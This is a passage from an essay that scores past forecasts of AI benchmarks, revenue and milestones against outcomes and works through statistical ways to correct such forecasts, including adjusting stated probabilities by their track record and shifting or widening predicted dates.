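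A larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast dangers to humanity. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which have known outcomes. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| What happened | Subject experts | Superforecasters |
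|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had forecast 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Assuming from the AI results that technology always arrives sooner than expected would have made the climate forecasts worse.

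Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, but individuals in neither group beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the median still did not beat extending the trend. The institute points out that many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit simple rules.

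### Forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the website AI Digest about the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI describes the respondents as mostly junior, and half of them expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
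| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

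The benchmark forecasts were good, though less impressive than they look in the table. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the record to 24% on FrontierMath and 72% on SWE-bench. Figures from AI Futures Project imply that about two-thirds of the forecasters answered after the announcement. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected it later, so we can't tell from benchmark accuracy which group is right about when it will arrive.

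Revenue was the largest miss. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the December total at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied that revenue would grow about 3.4 times, but it grew about 4.8 times from the December total, to $30.4 billion. The old baseline and the low growth estimate each made the forecast too low by a factor of about 1.4, so each accounts for roughly half of the error. Anyone adjusting a forecast should first check that its starting figure is current.

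Forecasters also put the chance that OpenAI would raise its danger ratings for its own models at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three, which gave the forecasts a Brier score of 0.26. Many forecasters had doubted that a model could give people without expertise real help with such weapons.

Ajeya Cotra, who finished third in the survey, scored her own forecasts in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. Her benchmark forecasts were somewhat too high, and her revenue forecast of $17 billion was far too low. She noted that this was the opposite of the usual view that people underestimate test scores and overestimate how useful AI will be. It was also the opposite of Prieto's findings for Metaculus, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023.

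### Forecasts for 2026

Some forecasts for the end of this year have already proved too low. Several concern the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation group METR, the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes at a given success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May, when the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes.

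Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the same panel, including his own. In August 2025 he expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, more than most of the panel did. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest forecasters were almost exactly right about the same test for 2025, so the size of the error depended heavily on who was forecasting. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

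Surveys of researchers again predicted progress in mathematics far too late. Todd reports that in the 2024 round, introduced in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the median date for AI solving an open mathematical problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. He adds that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, 28 years earlier. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, which would give him a Brier score of 0.86 if the solution stands.

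Cotra listed ten tasks for 2026 and gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of the first five by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of the other five. She graded them in August (Planned Obsolescence (2026)). In the 80% group, AI had finished a Pokémon game, solved the hardest Olympiad problem and probably made a passable visual novel. A four-minute film with a plot looked close, and she could not tell whether AI could organize a child's birthday party. In the 20% group, AI had arguably written a publishable mathematics paper, although it might not have been able to explain its results well enough. It had not planned a wedding, made a festival-quality film, designed a first-rate text game or matched a strong player at a new card game.

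She concluded that AI was progressing through the tasks 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities look more accurate than that. They imply four successes in the first group and one in the second by the end of the year, and by August AI had managed about three in the first and arguably one in the second. A task with an 80% chance of being done by December should often be done by August. Her clearer miss was the time horizon at 50% success. She had forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, which already looked too low in March.

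### Ignored trends and misleading tests

Many of these forecasters had a trend line available and did not use it. Epoch AI read the reasons people gave for their forecasts on Cybench, the hacking test on which the median forecast was 20 points too low. Some wrote that the test looked hard but did not explain how this led to their number. Others assumed that AI companies would not publish high scores on a hacking test.

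The expert panel's time-horizon forecasts conflict in a similar way. Going from 1.5 hours in late April to 3.4 hours at the end of December means doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the horizon would pass eight hours in the fall of 2027. Yet the median expert gave even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030. Both forecasts can be right only if progress slows sharply just after the first one comes due. The superforecasters said 2028, which requires a much smaller slowdown.

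Todd says his early forecasts were too low partly because he treated a rise from 10% to 20% as a much larger step than a rise from 2% to 4%. On many tests, low scores grow by multiplication, so the two steps are the same size.

Extending a trend is only useful if it is the right trend. Anyone who extended OpenAI's 2018 trend for computing power got a badly wrong forecast. In early 2025, Todd could not tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Progress stayed on the new trend. Neither trend led to the halfway value, so a forecaster who thinks two trends are equally likely should state a range wide enough to cover both.

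A high test score also doesn't necessarily mean a system can do useful work. RE-Bench tasks are tidy, with quick feedback and little parallel work, so a system can beat human experts on them without being able to run a research project. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) cites a METR trial in which software developers took longer on their tasks when allowed to use early-2025 AI tools. Christiano drew a similar lesson from driverless cars. This lesson can be taken too far, though, because AI revenue grew much faster in 2025 and 2026 than even enthusiasts had expected.

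### Adjusting a probability by its record

One way to adjust a forecast is to combine it with the record of similar forecasts. Let p be the stated probability, and let s be the number of successes among n past forecasts that carried about the same probability. Let k be the weight given to the stated number, measured in imaginary past cases. Then

adjusted probability = (k × p + s) / (k + n)

Levermore's table provides a simple case. Seven milestones had a stated chance of between 50% and 89% by early 2023, and three had happened. If the stated 50% counts for as much as ten past cases, of which five came true, the result is

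(5 + 3) / (10 + 7) = 8 / 17 ≈ 47%

The record hardly changes the forecast. The choice of k = 10 is a judgment, but it matters little here, because the forecast would be 44% with k = 2 and 49% with k = 50.

Nobody seems to have published a rescoring of the full list for 2026, so the next sums use the author's own grades from earlier. By mid-2026, the people who named years had 19 tasks in the same band, and AI had reached at least nine of them. That gives

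(5 + 9) / (10 + 19) = 14 / 29 ≈ 48%

The other ten tasks have not been fully resolved. If AI had managed all of them, the share achieved would be 24 / 29, or 83%, so 48% is the minimum. When a researcher in 2016 gave a task even odds within ten years, readers should have accepted that probability or raised it.

The result is worse for the nine milestones that had at least a 90% chance of being reached by mid-2026, of which AI had definitely reached four. Counting the 90% forecast as ten cases, nine of them successes, gives an adjusted figure of (9 + 4) / (10 + 9), or 68%. If AI had reached the other five too, the figure would be 95%, so checking whether it has now reached them would do more to settle how well calibrated the researchers were than any other check on the 2016 survey.

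The record is weaker evidence when task outcomes are correlated. With the illustrative correlation of 0.2 used earlier, the 19 tasks would provide about as much information as four independent ones, and the 50% forecast would fall to 49%.

### Moving every date

The simplest correction is to multiply every predicted waiting time by the same factor. Levermore's rough test of this on the 2016 forecasts gave no reason to lengthen or shorten the predicted waits.

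The AI Futures Project applied a uniform correction to its own forecast. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI taking over all coding at about the start of 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year. In February 2026 the group compared its figures for 2025 with events and found progress running at about 65% of the predicted pace. It then stretched the remaining schedule to match. The start of 2027 was 21 months after publication, and

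21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months

which moves it to late 2027. The end of the process moves to about mid-2029.

The 65% depends on which of two reasonable averages one uses. The group averaged over categories such as revenue and computing. The median of the 15 separate predictions was 84%, but seven of them concerned computing power, which the group thought less informative than what AI could do. At 84%, full automation of coding would arrive around May 2027. Superintelligence would arrive in mid-2028, about a year earlier than at 65%.

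The group's later changes of mind are a better argument against uniform shifts. FutureSearch, whose forecasters had thought the scenario too fast, reports that the group moved toward later dates during 2025 and that two members moved back toward earlier ones in early 2026. In August the most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave even odds that an AI company would prefer automated researchers to the best human ones before 2029. In November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all put this milestone in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. It is too early to tell which of these dates is best, but the group's own forecasts kept changing in the year after it estimated a factor from one year's results.

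Shifting forecast dates is easier to justify when the shift applies to one kind of forecaster. Todd suggests that what AI company leaders predicted within six months took six to 18, so he would multiply their predicted waits by one to three. His range is based on 18 months of claims about software, and even tripling the wait would not have made Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis within a year correct. Politicians' deadlines also need adjusting, since three of von der Leyen's four proposals took more than three times as long as she had promised.

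### Correcting by field

Levermore's seven milestones suggest a different correction, based on the type of task. All four misses involved games or laundry, and all three successes involved text or images. If each group starts with ten imaginary cases, five of them successes, adding the real results raises a 50% forecast about text or images to (5 + 3) / (10 + 3), or 62%, and lowers one about games or physical tasks to (5 + 0) / (10 + 4), or 36%.

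A pattern found by looking at the results needs testing on new cases. The 19 tasks in the band in 2026 are all different from the original seven. AI had reached at least four of the six in language and code, and at least three of the six in games and physical work. That gives 56% and 50%, so most of the gap has disappeared. The size of the gap also depends on how the tasks are sorted. Explaining moves in a computer game is really a language task, and reclassifying it changes the figures to 59% and 47%. The new cases still show a gap in the same direction, but applying the full 2023 correction to them would have marked down games and robots too much.

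Later groups made errors of these kinds:

| Subject | Metaculus, to 2023 | Tournament of 2022 | Forecasts for 2025 | Forecasts for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Not separated | Too low | About right | Far too low |
| Other test scores | Too low | Too low | Two too low, one too high, one about right | Mostly too low |
| Economic figures | Slightly too high | Not yet due | Revenue about half the true figure | Revenue mostly too low |
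| Public attention | Not separated | Not separated | About three times too high | Not yet due |

The case for a separate correction is strongest in mathematics, where forecasts in the 2016, 2019 and 2024 surveys and the 2022 tournament were all too late. But AI now gets perfect marks at the Olympiad, so there are fewer mathematical milestones left to forecast. For economic figures, the error went from too high to too low within a few years. One later revenue estimate was half the true figure, and a forecaster who had learned from Metaculus to lower economic forecasts would have made it worse.

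The longest record broken down by subject comes from State of AI Report, an annual review that has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions since 2018 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. With half credit for partial hits, it scored 75% on predictions about industry up to 2024 and 38% on both geopolitics and investment. The report attributes most of its misses to timing. In 2023, for example, it predicted that somebody would spend over $1 billion on training a single model, which happened, but not within the year.

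This fits the other evidence that the timing of deals and government actions is hard to predict, but the numbers are small. Seven of the ten industry predictions were full hits, compared with two of the eight on geopolitics and investment. If the true hit rates were the same, a gap that large in this direction would appear by chance about 8% of the time. The chance of finding such a gap between some pair of subjects is higher, because these are the best and worst of nine. The writers also give no probabilities, so a 38% hit rate may just mean that they made bolder predictions about investment.

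### Widening the range

Nearly every group gave ranges that were too narrow, including the Metaculus users whom Dillon checked and the researchers surveyed in 2022. Lifland and colleagues now estimate that AI is speeding up AI progress by 1.7 times. They report that less than three months earlier, their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up at least that large by November 2026.

The formula for adjusting probabilities shows how much to widen. At most three of the 2022 survey's eight early arrivals had happened before the survey, which leaves at least five genuine ones among the other 29 milestones. Taking the stated 10% as worth ten cases gives

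(1 + 5) / (10 + 29) ≈ 15%

This is again a lower bound, because the forecasts had run for only a few months. So when a survey of researchers gives a 10% chance that AI will do something by a certain date, it is more reasonable to read that as 15% to 20%. The nine milestones from 2016 suggest reading a 90% chance as about 80%, the midpoint of the two figures that the open tasks allow.

Widening a forecast worsens its expected score if the forecaster was right in the first place. Compared with stating the true chance, saying 90% when it is 70% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.04, and so does saying 70% when it is 90%. The log score penalizes the overconfident mistake about a third more than the underconfident one. A forecaster who cares most about avoiding disastrous errors should therefore widen further than one who wants the best average score.

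Widening also can't correct a forecast whose middle is far from the truth, as the 2016 dates for the Putnam were.

### When the pace itself changes

Every correction so far assumes that the next few years will resemble the years in the record. Most of that record dates from before 2025, and progress has been faster since then. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that AI now masters tests within months that were meant to stay hard for years. METR estimated in the fall of 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues gave this estimate more weight than any other evidence when they moved their dates.

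Faster AI progress is a reason to shorten forecast timelines only for things that depend on AI research. It is no reason to expect parliaments or standards bodies to move faster, and robotics depends on handling physical objects as well as on better software. Cotra's easier milestones arrived early, but she does not think she should mechanically raise her probabilities for extreme events, because the tasks she chose were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

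Accuracy on short-range questions is also weak evidence of accuracy on long-range ones. In the 2022 tournament, the correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risks was close to zero. So the people who best forecast next year's benchmarks have not yet earned extra trust in their forecasts for the end of the century.

These corrections can be applied to the expert panel's 2026 forecast for artificial general intelligence, which has a median of 2050 and a middle range of 2039 to 2065. Multiplying or dividing the 24-year wait by 1.5, the larger of the two factors Levermore tested, gives 2062 or 2042, both within the panel's middle range. Halving the wait, as METR's estimate might suggest if the faster pace lasts, gives 2038, just outside that range.
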